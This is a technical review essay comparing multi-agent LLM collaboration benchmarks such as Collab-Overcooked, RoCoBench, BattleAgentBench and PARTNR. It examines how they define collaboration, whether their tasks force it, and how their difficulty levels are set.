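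Chen and colleagues do not list team collaboration among the abilities that the semi-cooperative game Bargain requires, and the other four games are purely competitive. So only one of the seven games tests whether a model can work with a teammate toward a shared result.

BattleAgentBench treats mixed motives more carefully. Wang and colleagues distinguish static cooperation, in which an agent's partners stay the same, from dynamic cooperation, in which agents from different teams may join forces temporarily. They compare static cooperation to badminton doubles, where two players cooperate with each other and compete against the other pair. In dynamic cooperation, two tanks from different teams might attack a common enemy and then turn on each other, because each team can win only by defeating all the others.

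| Stage | Cooperation | Partner of the model under test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None; one agent drives to a base | None |
| 3 | Static, with no opposing agents | A copy of itself |
| 4 | None; one agent against another | None |
| 5 | Static | A copy of itself |
| 6 | Dynamic | Yi-1.5-9B, if they form an alliance |
| 7 | Static and dynamic | A copy of itself, and Yi-1.5-9B in any alliance |

The partner matters because Yi-1.5-9B is a weak player. In the two driving stages, it advanced toward the base by an average of 1.9 on Wang and colleagues' distance measure, compared with 1.2 for random moves and 12.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A strong model in stage 6 might reasonably not ally with such a neighbor. It can also score without an alliance, since agents earn points for hitting tanks and bases with or without help. So although stage 6 allows dynamic cooperation, its scores do not show whether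 any took place.

*CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a still wider choice of relationships. It is a general-sum game, so one player's gain need not be an equal loss for the others. Players can sign treaties and write to each other freely in a chat box, and an alliance can allow more than one player to win.

The short scenarios use these possibilities much less. Most of the fourteen that Qi and colleagues list are about building or fighting, and only TradeTechs is about diplomacy. In TradeTechs, a player succeeds if it obtains at least one technology from another civilization. The player's aim is to get the best deal for its own side, so the scenario tests bargaining, which may benefit both sides without giving them a shared goal.

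The LLM workers that run a single civilization in CivRealm share a goal. In the version with an adviser, called Mastaba, the adviser only makes suggestions, and each worker chooses its own action. This puts Mastaba between CuisineWorld, where the planner's commands are binding, and TDW-MAT, where there is no planner above the agents. CivRealm does not require this teamwork, however, because a single model could control the same civilization.

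### Asking for help and responding to requests

Sun and colleagues define collaboration capability in Collab-Overcooked as the ability to initiate collaboration and the ability to respond to it. An agent initiates collaboration when it realizes that it cannot complete the task alone in the current situation and asks another agent for particular actions. An agent responds when it receives such a request, adjusts its own plan to the situation and produces the actions needed. An agent can fail at one without failing at the other, and Sun and colleagues score the two abilities separately.

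An order for a baked bell pepper shows both the request and the response. Bob has the oven and the recipe, but only Alice can reach the ingredients. Bob realizes he needs a pepper first, so he asks Alice to pick one up and put it on the counter, and she adds both actions to her plan. Sun and colleagues require the request to name the actions in the game's command format as well as in ordinary language, so "I could use some help over here" would not count. This format allows a program to check the request against the correct sequence of actions.

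Three more examples from their tests, all with the model DeepSeek-V3, show where they draw the line:

- Bob asks Alice to cut a pumpkin but forgets to ask her to put it on the chopping board first. Alice notices and adds the missing step. Sun and colleagues judge the request wrong and the response right.
- Bob asks correctly for a sliced cauliflower. Alice understands him but writes "dispenser" instead of the full name of the ingredient dispenser, so her first action fails and the rest cannot follow. The request is right and the response is wrong.
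- Bob forgets the chopping board again, this time with an eggplant, and Alice copies his incomplete list. Both are wrong.

The pumpkin example supports the definition, because a good partner does what the other person needs and not just what they said. The cauliflower example is less convincing, because Alice understood what Bob wanted and was willing to do it. She made a vocabulary mistake that she could have made just as easily while cooking alone.

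The definition tests whether an agent knows the limits of its own abilities and can turn that knowledge into a useful message, which a count of finished dishes misses. It leaves out other skills, most obviously parallel work. If two cooks agree that one will chop while the other boils, and neither needs anything from the other until the end, they have divided the labor sensibly without making the kind of request the definition requires. Neither of the two abilities in the definition includes this skill, although Sun and colleagues value it. Their prompt tells Bob to work in parallel with Alice and finish as fast as possible, and their reference action sequences overlap some of the work to save time.

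The definition also leaves out unasked help. Most of the recipes end with a soup, stew or other food in a dish, and only Alice can fetch dishes. If she put one on the counter before Bob asked, she would be anticipating his needs, but there would be no request for her to respond to. The tasks discourage such initiative anyway, because only Bob has the recipe. He makes most of the requests and Alice does most of the responding, although the definition lets either agent do both.

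The definition also covers only requests that an agent makes because it cannot do the job itself. In the TDW-MAT game described earlier, Alice considered asking Bob to collect the iPods from the office to save time, though she could have fetched them herself. The definition excludes this kind of ordinary delegation. It also excludes justified refusals, which BattleAgentBench allows when one tank proposes a plan to another.

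Zhang and colleagues made a broader list by watching their agents play. The agents shared progress and information, asked for help, responded to requests, changed plans to suit their partner and sometimes judged that it was better to say nothing. Asking and responding correspond to the two abilities in Collab-Overcooked, and changing plans overlaps with responding. Silence would have been better in one failed exchange, in which Alice saw Bob holding a container and an object, assumed that he didn't know how to use the container, and sent him instructions while he was already putting the object in. The list describes observed behavior, and Zhang and colleagues did not turn it into a score.

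Mandi and colleagues tested asking and responding separately before 2025, in RoCoBench-Text, where a model chooses the best question to put to another robot or the best reply to a question. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 57% of the time on questions and 86% on replies, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo did better on questions (48%) than on replies (30%). Other parts of the benchmark test whether a model can identify what a robot can reach and how it should adapt to something unexpected. Together, these parts cover roughly the three skills that Sun and colleagues consider essential for collaboration: awareness of one's own limits, communication and adaptation. The main difference is that a model in RoCoBench-Text picks answers in a written test, while an agent in Collab-Overcooked has to recognize unprompted, in the middle of a task, that it needs to ask.

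### The definition column

Sun and colleagues write that most benchmarks lack a formal definition of collaboration, but their table lists the definition as "NA" (missing data) for only two of the eight. Four others are listed as "E2E", which they expand to "end-to-end" in the caption without explaining what it means as a definition. It most likely means that these benchmarks equate collaboration with finishing the joint task.

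| Benchmark | Who decides | What counts as collaboration, stated or implied | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCoBench | One LLM per robot, or a central planner | Exchanging information and agreeing on a joint plan | NA |
| VillagerBench | Depends on the program; a central planner in VillagerAgent | Handling dependencies and sharing the work | E2E |
| LLMArena | Each player | Playing toward a shared score, in Hanabi only | PO |
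| CivRealm | Each civilization, sometimes with several LLMs inside it | Alliances, treaties and trade | NA |
| BattleAgentBench | Each tank | Fixed teams and temporary alliances | E2E |
| TDW-MAT | Each of two agents | Working together more efficiently than alone | E2E |
| CuisineWorld | One dispatcher | Keeping several robots productive | E2E |
| Collab-Overcooked | Each of two agents | Initiating and responding | PO |

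The E2E entries are defensible, but they put very different setups under one label. CuisineWorld and TDW-MAT have the same entry, although a single model makes all the decisions in CuisineWorld and two agents decide separately in TDW-MAT. The entry for BattleAgentBench omits the benchmark's distinction between static and dynamic cooperation, the most explicit classification of partners in the group.

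NA is reasonable for CivRealm, where cooperation is one strategy among many, but too harsh for RoCoBench. Although Mandi and colleagues don't formally define collaboration, they identify the communication skills they want from a robot and test them one by one. This is closer to a process-oriented account than anything in LLMArena.

The PO entry for LLMArena is the hardest to justify. It may refer to the rewards that Chen and colleagues use to judge individual actions. In ConnectFour, for example, they reward a move by how much it improves the player's position on the board. This reward scores the steps of a game, but the two players are opponents.

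## Can one agent finish the task alone?

A team's score is a poor measure of teamwork if one agent can do all the work, which is the first weakness that Sun and colleagues find in earlier benchmarks. In *PARTNR* (2024), Meta's study of household tasks, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues reported that people completed 93% of the tasks alone and 91% with a robot whose actions an LLM chose. The robot did only 16% of the subtasks in the successful runs. When a second LLM took the human's place, the pair completed 73% of the tasks, even though the simulator gave both agents flawless perception and movement. The people had made up for the robot's mistakes, which the 91% score doesn't show.

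A task forces collaboration if its rules prevent any one agent from carrying out all the steps, however long it takes. Time pressure can make a second agent useful without making it necessary. In CuisineWorld, for example, one robot might fail to fill a rush of orders before they expire, but it could cook any one of the dishes by itself.

### Ways to force collaboration

A benchmark can prevent one agent from finishing alone by separating the resources, as the counter does in the Forced Coordination kitchen of Overcooked-AI. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), the weaker player limits the team's score in this kitchen because each player has a separate job. Learning is also harder, since the player with the onions earns no reward until its partner can use them. Dong and colleagues compared six programs across the five Overcooked-AI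 kitchens, and every program scored lowest in Forced Coordination. Their own VillagerAgent earned 120 points there, or six soups in 400 timesteps, compared with 304 points in Asymmetric Advantages. The kitchens also differ in layout and walking distance, so the divided resources may not explain the whole gap.

Researchers can also give one agent knowledge that another needs. In RoCoBench's Make Sandwich task, for example, neither robot can see the food on the other's side of the table. Private knowledge forces collaboration only when the agent that has it lacks the means to use it. A cook who knows the recipe and can reach the whole kitchen can make the dish alone.

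Agents depend on each other more strictly when their actions must happen at the same time. Some of VillagerBench's escape rooms open only when agents stand on all the pressure plates at once, which one agent can't do. In RoCoBench's Arrange Cabinet, two robots hold the doors open while a third takes out the cups. A cook in a divided kitchen can leave an onion on the counter and walk away, but the two robots must keep holding the doors until the cups are out.

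Unequal abilities have a similar effect to separate resources, but they limit what an agent can do instead of where it can go. Dong and colleagues tested this with three agents making rabbit stew in Minecraft. In one version, all three could cook, mine and attack animals. In the other, each had only one of these abilities, plus seven actions common to all, so an agent that caught a rabbit could not cook it. Average completion fell from 57% to 37%. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to bottlenecks, in which one agent waits for another to finish. They used a single recipe and ran each version six times, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

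### Collab-Overcooked's divided kitchen

Sun and colleagues combined separate resources, unequal abilities and private knowledge. They took the Forced Coordination layout and gave each side more equipment:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies | Ingredients, dishes | None |
| Equipment | Chopping board, blender | Pot, oven |
| Serving point | No | Yes |
| Counter | Yes | Yes |
| Recipe | No | Yes |

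The equipment allows only Alice to cut and stir, and only Bob to boil, bake, fill a dish and deliver an order. Each can carry one item at a time, and they can pass an item only by putting it on the counter. A wrong delivery removes the food from the game, which often makes the task impossible to complete.

Baked Pumpkin Soup, one of the 30 dishes, goes as follows:

1. Bob reads in the recipe that the pumpkin has to be in slices. He can reach neither the pumpkins nor the chopping board, so he asks Alice for sliced pumpkin.
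2. Alice picks up a pumpkin, puts it on the board, cuts it, picks up the slices and places them on the counter.
3. Bob takes the slices, puts them in the oven and bakes them for three timesteps.
4. Alice fetches a dish and leaves it on the counter. She can do this while the oven is running, provided that Bob has asked her in time.
5. Bob moves the baked slices to the pot and cooks them for three timesteps.
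6. Bob picks up the dish, fills it with soup and delivers it.

The reference action sequence contains seven actions for Alice and nine for Bob. Two items, the slices and the dish, cross the counter, and Bob can't finish unless he has both.

The paper is inconsistent about whether all its tasks require collaboration. Sun and colleagues write in the introduction that their tasks strictly require it, and they repeat this when they explain the kitchen's design. Between these passages, they write that the benchmark encourages collaboration, "with some cases enforcing collaboration as a requirement for task success".

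The stronger wording fits the 30 dishes. Every dish starts with an ingredient that only Alice can reach and ends with a delivery that only Bob can make, so at least one item has to cross the counter. This is true even of a boiled egg, for which Alice only has to put the egg within Bob's reach. The weaker wording fits the software as a whole, because other researchers can edit the layout file to build a kitchen where one cook can reach everything.

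The counter forces the cooks to exchange food and dishes. Only the private recipe forces them to talk, because the game shows both cooks the state of the whole kitchen. If Alice knew the recipe too, she could slice the pumpkin and leave it on the counter without Bob telling her anything. Some dish names make talking less necessary, since an assistant who knew that the order was for Baked Potato Slices could guess most of her part.

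### Checking the "forced" column

In the comparison table, Sun and colleagues mark only their own benchmark as forcing collaboration. RoCoBench gets "Partial" and the other six get a cross. The rules of each benchmark support most of these entries:

| Benchmark | Entry | Can one agent carry out every step? | Entry the rules support |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCoBench | Partial | In one task of six, and in some versions of another | Partial |
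| VillagerBench | No | Yes in building and cooking; no in escape rooms that need simultaneous actions | Partial |
| LLMArena | No | No in Hanabi; the other six games give the tested model no teammate | Partial |
| CivRealm | No | Yes; one model can run a civilization, and treaties are optional | No |
| BattleAgentBench | No | Yes; any tank can both defend and attack | No |
| TDW-MAT | No | Yes, with enough time; both agents have the same abilities | No |
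| CuisineWorld | No | Yes; every robot can reach every station | No |
| Collab-Overcooked | Yes | No | Yes |

TDW-MAT has a cross because it measures cooperation as the gain over an agent working alone, which makes sense only if one agent can finish the task. CuisineWorld is an even clearer case, because its dispatcher always works alone.

In CivRealm, a player can't complete the TradeTechs scenario without another civilization, but the two sides have no shared goal, so the scenario requires a transaction rather than collaboration. TicTacToe also requires two players but doesn't test teamwork.

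Hanabi is the only one of LLMArena's seven games that forces collaboration, because its two players share one score and each holds cards that the team needs. If one player only discarded, the other could not complete the fireworks however well it played. Sun and colleagues mark LLMArena with a cross for forced collaboration, which is right for the benchmark as a whole but does not reflect Hanabi.

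VillagerBench deserves "Partial" more clearly. Its construction and cooking tasks let one agent do everything, and Dong and colleagues report that a single agent completed the simplest building in full. Its escape rooms with plates and switches don't let one agent do everything, though they are a small part of the benchmark, and the puzzles vary, so some may not need two agents at once. Still, Sun and colleagues give RoCoBench credit for mixing forced and unforced tasks, and VillagerBench mixes them too.

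For RoCoBench, the documentation by Mandi and colleagues of what each robot can reach or hold makes it possible to check the tasks one by one:

| Task | Limits on the robots | Can one robot finish alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep Floor | Alice holds the dustpan, Bob the broom | No |
| Arrange Cabinet | Alice reaches the left door, Bob the right door, and Chad the right door and the cups | No |
| Sort Cubes | Each robot reaches three of the seven panels, including only one target panel | No, unless only one cube is out of place |
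| Make Sandwich | Each robot reaches the food on its own side | Only if the recipe uses food from one side |
| Move Rope | Each robot can move any end of the rope within its reach | Not as intended; the robots are supposed to lift the rope over the wall together |
| Pack Grocery | Both robots can pick up and place every object | Yes |

"Partial" is therefore correct, but it could suggest that about half the tasks force collaboration. Pack Grocery is the only task that one robot could clearly finish alone. A second robot may even get in the way, because the groceries lie close together and the arms have to avoid colliding.

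The results from RoCoBench also show that forced collaboration is separate from difficulty, since a task can be impossible for one robot and still easy for two. Mandi and colleagues ran each task 20 times with GPT-4 agents that discussed their plans. The agents had their lowest success rate, 44%, in Pack Grocery, and one of their highest, 95%, in Sweep Floor. Packing groceries is hard because the agents must write out a path for each arm, while the dustpan and broom need only a few well-ordered commands.

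The answer also depends on whether "agent" means a robot or the LLM that controls it. When Mandi and colleagues let one LLM control all the robots with full information, it completed Sweep Floor in every run and Arrange Cabinet in 90% of runs, although no single robot could have done either task. Similarly, one LLM could do the tasks in Collab-Overcooked without a partner if it controlled both Alice and Bob. The divided kitchen forces LLM agents to collaborate only because Sun and colleagues give each cook its own LLM.

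### PARTNR: when only one partner needs help

These examples all concern whether any agent can finish alone, but the answer may differ between partners. PARTNR, Meta's benchmark, pairs a human with a robot that has fewer abilities in a simulated house. Its 100,000 tasks span 60 houses and are phrased as everyday requests, such as tidying the family room. An LLM proposed the tasks and a simulator filtered out impossible ones. People then corrected 1,000 examples, which the LLM adapted to other rooms and objects.

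Chang and colleagues distinguish four characteristics, and a task may combine the last three:

- Constraint-free tasks let either partner do any part in any order, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink.
- Spatial tasks specify how objects should be arranged, such as putting books next to each other on a shelf.
- Temporal tasks fix an order, such as removing the candles from the table before bringing the plates.
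- Heterogeneous tasks include something the robot cannot do, such as washing dishes, filling a cup or switching on an appliance.

If the request is to wash the dishes and put them on the shelves, the robot can carry the plates to the sink and put them away once they are clean, but the human has to wash them. A good robot partner has to recognize what it can't do and plan its work around the human's.

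The human, however, can both wash and carry, and so can do the whole job alone. That is why people working alone completed 93% of a set of 1,000 tasks, the same share as pairs of people. Pairs were faster, averaging about 2,370 simulation steps against about 3,050 for single players. Heterogeneous tasks therefore force only the robot to collaborate. PARTNR does not force collaboration under the strict definition, which requires that no single agent can finish alone.

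LLM agents' success rate was 20% lower on heterogeneous tasks and 27% lower on temporal tasks than on constraint-free ones. Knowing what only the partner can do was therefore difficult, but keeping steps in the right order was harder, and a single agent has that problem too.

The robot in the original PARTNR could explore, move around, open and close furniture, pick up and place objects, wait and finish. It could not ask for help in words, so it had to draw conclusions from watching the human. *LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) added an action for sending messages and called the result PARTNR-Dialog. There, a robot with a dirty plate can tell its partner that the plate needs washing, which brings the heterogeneous tasks closer to Collab-Overcooked, where Bob makes requests.

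Chang and colleagues' table comparing PARTNR with earlier benchmarks has the same kind of gap as Sun and colleagues' table, because one label for a whole benchmark hides differences between its tasks. The table lists Overcooked-AI as having only constraint-free tasks, although the counter in Forced Coordination prevents either player from doing every part. It also lists PARTNR as the only benchmark with heterogeneous tasks, but Sweep Floor fits their definition, because the robot with the dustpan cannot sweep and the robot with the broom cannot empty the dustpan.

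### Does forcing collaboration hide a more useful skill?

A common objection to forced collaboration is that it is artificial. People who work together can usually do parts of each other's jobs, and much of the skill lies in judging when help is worth the effort. A cook who can reach the onions should normally fetch them without asking. If the kitchen is divided so that the cook can't reach them, asking is the only option and no such judgement is needed.

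Collab-Overcooked goes further by including this in the agent's instructions. Bob is told that he cannot complete all the steps alone, that only the assistant, Alice, can take ingredients from the dispenser, and that he should ask her for them. He therefore does not have to discover that he needs a partner, but he still has to work out which ingredient he needs, what Alice should do with it and when to ask.

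Agents without such limits do make poor judgements about help. Zhou and colleagues describe a failed episode in which one agent kept asking its partner to put objects on a table and never picked them up itself. In Chang and colleagues' tests, two LLM agents acting separately had the same 73% success rate as one agent alone, but they took about 3,300 steps, compared with about 2,500 for the single agent. They repeated their partner's work or moved objects irrelevant to the task, and the share of this wasted effort was four times as high as for a single agent. A benchmark in which every task forces collaboration could not have shown this, because a lone agent would score zero and any team that finished would look like an improvement.

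Sun and colleagues reply that real applications often require collaboration, and that benchmarks which leave it optional misstate how much it contributes. Forced dependence is less artificial than it looks in a game kitchen. A robot without hands suited to washing dishes needs someone else to wash them, and a robot arm bolted to one end of a table needs help with objects at the other end. Collaboration is also easier to verify in forced tasks, because a finished dish proves that an exchange took place, whereas in an open kitchen a researcher has to check the record to see who did what.

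But we can be certain only that the agents exchanged something. *Beyond Task Success*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines how well they do so. It extends Collab-Overcooked with layouts in which either agent can finish the dish alone. The agents can still collaborate to save effort, and they choose whether doing so is worthwhile.

The paper treats each game as a cooperative Markov game with a fixed maximum length. The players share a reward, and at each step the next state depends on the current state and both players' actions. The researchers use the record of each game to assess whether the agents avoid redundant actions, respond to requests in time, send useful signals and cope with different partners. They tested three families of LLMs and varied which model took which role, so the same two models could be paired with their roles swapped.

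Agents often had high success rates but coordinated poorly. They performed redundant actions, answered requests late or not at all, and relied on the verifier, the program that checks whether an action is valid, to correct their mistakes. Results depended strongly on which model played which role. Prompting aids based on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends, improved some measures but did not reliably remove the coordination faults.

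These results weaken both positions. A team that has to collaborate may succeed even after several ignored requests, so success doesn't show that its agents collaborated well. Making collaboration optional doesn't solve this problem unless researchers also examine the agents' steps or compare the team with a solo baseline. A more informative test would have the same agents cook the same dish both in a kitchen divided by a counter and in an open one. An agent that makes sensible requests across the counter, but keeps asking for onions within its own reach when the counter is gone, can follow instructions about its partner but can't judge when it needs help.

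## How is task difficulty set, and do the levels compare?

The comparison table by Sun and colleagues lists how many difficulty levels four of the eight benchmarks have: three each for VillagerBench and BattleAgentBench, six for Collab-Overcooked and thirteen for CuisineWorld. The levels are not on a common scale because each benchmark sets them by its own rule. A higher level can mean more kitchen tools, more tanks on the map, or more actions that one cook has to request from another.

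The rules also add different kinds of difficulty. Some tasks are hard because the plan is long, as in a thirty-step recipe, or because the space is difficult to picture. A single agent in control of everything would find them just as hard. Other tasks are hard to coordinate because agents have to hand things over, act at the same moment or share what they know. For example, turning a sofa in a doorway takes only a few movements, but two people have to make them together.

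### CuisineWorld: tools and the pace of orders

*MindAgent* groups CuisineWorld's 33 dishes by difficulty, judged mainly by how many cooking tools they need. This gives 12 game levels, three in each of four classes (entry, simple, intermediate and advanced). The level numbers don't follow the order of difficulty. For example, level 7 is in the entry class and level 3 is intermediate.

The researchers also ran each level at five intervals between orders, from relaxed to overloaded. GPT-4, dispatching two kitchen robots, completed an average of 32% of orders at the shortest interval and 94% at the longest. Judging whether 32% is a poor result would require knowing how many orders a perfect dispatcher could have filled.

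Extra tools lengthen the plan for a dish. When orders come faster, the dispatcher must keep several dishes going and stop two robots from needing the same pan at once. One model issues all the commands, so both changes make the game harder for a single player, whereas in most teams faster orders would create a coordination problem.

The difficulty classes do not predict scores well. Over the three levels in each class, two-robot teams averaged 0.71 in entry, 0.62 in simple, 0.73 in intermediate and 0.64 in advanced. Teams of three and teams of four also averaged highest on intermediate levels and lowest on simple ones.

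One likely reason is that the researchers chose the five intervals separately for each level and gave complex dishes more time before they expired. At the shortest interval, the two-robot tests had 54 orders on level 0 (entry) but only 23 on level 5 (advanced). Orders therefore came more slowly for harder dishes, which offset some of the added difficulty.

### VillagerBench: dependency scores

Dong and colleagues calculate difficulty with formulas, one for each kind of Minecraft task. They call the result "dependency complexity", or D. For cooking, the formula is

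D = Σ mᵢ × dᵢ

where mᵢ is the quantity of ingredient i in the final recipe and dᵢ is the number of steps needed to obtain or make it. The recipe for rabbit stew calls for one each of five ingredients. Dong and colleagues don't list the step counts, so the ones below are assumptions: taking something from a chest, hunting an animal and using a furnace each count as one step.

| Ingredient | Quantity | Assumed steps | Adds to D |
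|---|---|---|---|
| Baked potato | 1 | Take a potato, bake it | 2 |
| Cooked rabbit | 1 | Hunt a rabbit, cook it | 2 |
| Bowl | 1 | Take it from a chest | 1 |
| Carrot | 1 | Take it from a chest | 1 |
| Brown mushroom | 1 | Take it from a chest | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

If the chest had no bowl, an agent would have to cut wood, turn it into planks and craft the bowl. That makes three steps instead of one and raises D to 9. The same recipe can therefore have different scores in different worlds.

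The formula adds up the steps whether or not agents can do them in parallel. In the stew, one agent can bake the potato while the other hunts. A single-ingredient dish that needed seven consecutive steps would also score 7, but a second agent could do little except wait. Despite its name, the score measures the amount of work more than coordination.

For the escape rooms, D is the total number of conditions the team must meet, which a program finds by searching from the exit back to the entrance. A route through three rooms with one, two and two conditions has a D of 5. The formula counts two conditions both for a room where two agents must stand on two pressure plates at once and for a room where one agent can pull two levers in turn, although only the first needs teamwork.

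The building formula adds up three terms for each block:

- 1/EP, where EP is what Dong and colleagues call the effective path for placing the block among its neighbors;
- the block's height above the ground, multiplied by a weight;
- a dig score, if an agent has to mine the block first.

In the flower-bed blueprint described earlier, the three flowers stand one block above the grass, so each adds one unit of height and the grass adds none. The agents took their blocks from a chest in the tests, so the dig score is zero. Height mostly makes building harder for the individual agent, who may need a ladder of dirt. It requires coordination when one agent has to wait for another to finish the layer below.

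None of the three formulas includes the number of agents. They also use different units, so a building with D = 20 is not necessarily harder than an escape route with D = 10. Dong and colleagues sort the escape rooms into five difficulty levels. When they compare the cost of running two agent programs, they use the labels easy, medium and hard without tying them to particular values of D.

### BattleAgentBench: more tanks and more teams

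Wang and colleagues set difficulty by the number of agents and their relationships. Level 1 has one agent, level 2 has two, and level 3 has four or more. They included the single-agent level because a poor result in a crowded battle could come from weak basic skills or weak cooperation, and testing driving and shooting separately helps tell these apart. None of the other three groups builds this distinction into its levels.

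The stages present different situations, and a later stage does not always demand more collaboration. Stage 2 adds only the ten NPC tanks, which make the game harder for the player but add no teamwork. Stage 3 adds a partner and new goals, so the difficulty of the game and the need for teamwork increase together. Stage 4 drops cooperation, and stage 6 has as many agents as stage 5 but divides them into more teams.

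Scores do not fall as the levels rise, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 4.8 points on level 2 and 7.2 on level 3, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, went from 2.3 to 4.1. The score for random moves also rose, from 0.1 to 0.4. The larger battles have more targets. Stage 3 has one enemy base and stage 6 has three, and each hit on a base is worth five points. In stage 7, the score also combines the points of two agents. Level 1 uses a different measure, the distance an agent travels toward the base, so its results cannot be compared with the others.

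### Collab-Overcooked: requested actions

Sun and colleagues set a dish's level by the minimum number of collaborative actions it needs, which are actions one cook carries out at the other's request. In practice these are Alice's actions, because Bob has the recipe. The six levels require 2, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 17 collaborative actions. The steps between levels are therefore 3, 2, 2, 3 and 5, although they describe the increase as linear.

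The totals follow from the kitchen's rules. Alice needs two actions to pass Bob an ingredient: picking it up and putting it on the counter. If she has to cut or mash it, she needs three more, because she must put it in the utensil, process it and pick it up again. Fetching a dish takes two. This gives a simple formula:

actions = 2 × ingredients + 3 × ingredients that Alice processes + 2 × dishes fetched

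| Level | Example | Ingredients | Processed by Alice | Dishes fetched | Alice's actions | Items crossing the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boiled Egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Baked Potato Slices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | Baked Pumpkin Soup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | Sliced Pumpkin and Chickpea Stew | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | Mashed Carrot and Chickpea Patty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
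| 6 | Potato Carrot and Onion Patty | 3 | 3 | 1 | 17 | 4 |

The paper's breakdown lists one dish for level 2, which is probably a mistake. With a dish, Alice would need seven actions, the same as on level 3, but the paper gives five for level 2.

This rule comes closer than the others to counting collaboration, but it also counts solo work. No extra item crosses the counter between levels 1 and 2 or between levels 4 and 5. At level 2, Alice has to slice the food before handing it over, and at level 5 she processes a second ingredient and Bob has one more cooking step. A perfect request followed by five correct actions is still one exchange. Longer jobs do make communication harder, though, because Bob's request has to name every action in order, and he forgot the chopping board twice in the examples described earlier.

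The number of requested actions also leaves out Bob's own work. On level 3, he has to bake the food and then boil it, whereas on level 2 he cooks it only once, so the level 3 recipe is harder for him to follow.

Sun and colleagues keep time pressure roughly constant by setting each dish's time limit at 1.5 times its shortest possible completion time. Because longer dishes get longer limits, GPT-4o's fall from 94% success on level 1 to 4% on level 6 isn't caused by a fixed time limit. The multiplier also affects difficulty separately. When they reduced it to 1, which leaves no room for a wasted step, GPT-4o failed most of the tasks.

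### Adding levels to RoCoBench

RoCoBench has no difficulty levels. The closest equivalent is the workspace-overlap rating that Mandi and colleagues gave each task, but it doesn't predict success. Sweep Floor and Pack Grocery are both rated medium, yet the GPT-4 agents that discussed their plans succeeded more than twice as often at Sweep Floor.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration*, created harder versions of three of the tasks and called the result DV-RoCoBench, for "difficult variants". They wanted to test a method in which a separately trained program scores the model's plans before the robots act. The robots and their actions are the same as in RoCoBench, but the goals vary:

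- Sweep Floor has five levels, with two to six cubes to sweep up. The first three levels have seven cubes on the table and the last two have nine, so the robots must also leave some cubes alone.
- Make Sandwich has four levels, with recipes of three, five, seven and nine items.
- Sort Cubes has five levels, based on the total distance between the three cubes and their target panels.

At higher difficulty, Sweep Floor mostly becomes longer. For each cube, Alice has to place the dustpan and Bob has to sweep, so the robots repeat the same joint action. The extra cubes that they must ignore make the scene easier to misread, and Zhang and colleagues expected models to make more factual errors as a result. Sandwiches with more ingredients also need longer plans, but the robots have to switch turns more often only if the ingredients alternate between the two sides of the table.

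Sort Cubes is different because each robot can reach only part of the row. If the blue square starts one panel from its target, Alice can move it herself. If it starts on panel 4 or 5, Bob has to pass it to her via panel 3. If it starts on panel 6 or 7, Chad has to pass it to Bob first. Distance is therefore a reasonable but rough measure of coordination. For example, starting the square on panel 5 instead of panel 4 increases the distance but not the number of robots involved.

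Zhang and colleagues ran Mandi and colleagues' dialogue method ten times on each level with GPT-4 Turbo. It completed the four sandwich recipes, from shortest to longest, in 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of runs. Every run had a limit of 15 steps, so some of this drop could come from the smaller margin for error on longer recipes rather than from their length itself. The seven-item recipe takes at least 8 steps, and a central planner finished the three- and five-item recipes in 4 and 6, which suggests that the minimum is one step more than the number of items. If so, the limit is almost four times the minimum for the shortest recipe but only 1.5 times for the longest. The dialogue method completed every Sort Cubes run, although its average number of steps rose from 1.1 on the easiest level to 7.4 on the hardest.

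### Checking the level and task counts

Sun and colleagues write each entry in the complexity column as levels/tasks, with NA for missing data.

| Benchmark | Entry | What the papers describe | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCoBench | NA/6 | No levels; six tasks | Yes |
| VillagerBench | 3/9 | 100 building tasks, 100 cooking tasks and 25 escape rooms; five levels for the escape rooms | No |
| LLMArena | NA/7 | No levels; seven games | Yes |
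| CivRealm | NA/100k | A full game and fourteen kinds of short scenario | Depends on what counts as a task |
| BattleAgentBench | 3/3 | Three levels; seven stages | Levels only |
| TDW-MAT | NA/2 | No levels; a food version and a version with other objects | Yes |
| CuisineWorld | 13/39 | 12 levels in the text, 13 in the appendix; 33 dishes | Levels only, by the appendix |
| Collab-Overcooked | 6/30 | Six levels; 30 dishes | Yes |

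The figure of 13 levels for CuisineWorld comes from the appendix to the first version of *MindAgent*, which illustrates levels 0 to 12. The paper's main text gives 12 levels, and its results omit level 6. The source of the 39 tasks is less clear. The figure may count each of the 13 levels once for each team size of two, three or four robots. It could also come from a later release with more dishes, since users can add dishes by editing a file.

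VillagerBench's three levels may be easy, medium and hard, and its nine tasks may be three kinds of task at three grades each, but that would not fit the escape rooms, which have five grades. BattleAgentBench's count of three tasks may simply repeat its number of levels. Wang and colleagues list six different goals for its seven stages, so neither goals nor stages would give three tasks. CivRealm's 100,000 tasks are presumably individual game situations, not kinds of task.

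The entries that match are not equivalent either, because "task" means different things in different benchmarks. The 100 cooking tasks in VillagerBench are 36 versions of a cake and 64 of rabbit stew. The 30 tasks in Collab-Overcooked are 30 dishes, but each of the six levels has one workflow, and its five dishes differ only in their ingredients. VillagerBench therefore has more cooking tasks than Collab-Overcooked but far fewer dishes.

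DV-RoCoBench is not in the table, although Sun and colleagues cite its paper for another reason. Its value could be either 5/3 or 5/14, depending on whether we count its three tasks or its 14 variants.

### Can the levels be compared?

Difficulty levels are not comparable across these benchmarks. "Level 3" means seven requested actions in Collab-Overcooked, at least four tanks in BattleAgentBench and a group of intermediate dishes in CuisineWorld, so a model's success at level 3 in one is no reason to expect success at level 3 in another. A benchmark with 13 levels also does not necessarily cover a wider range of difficulty than one with three.

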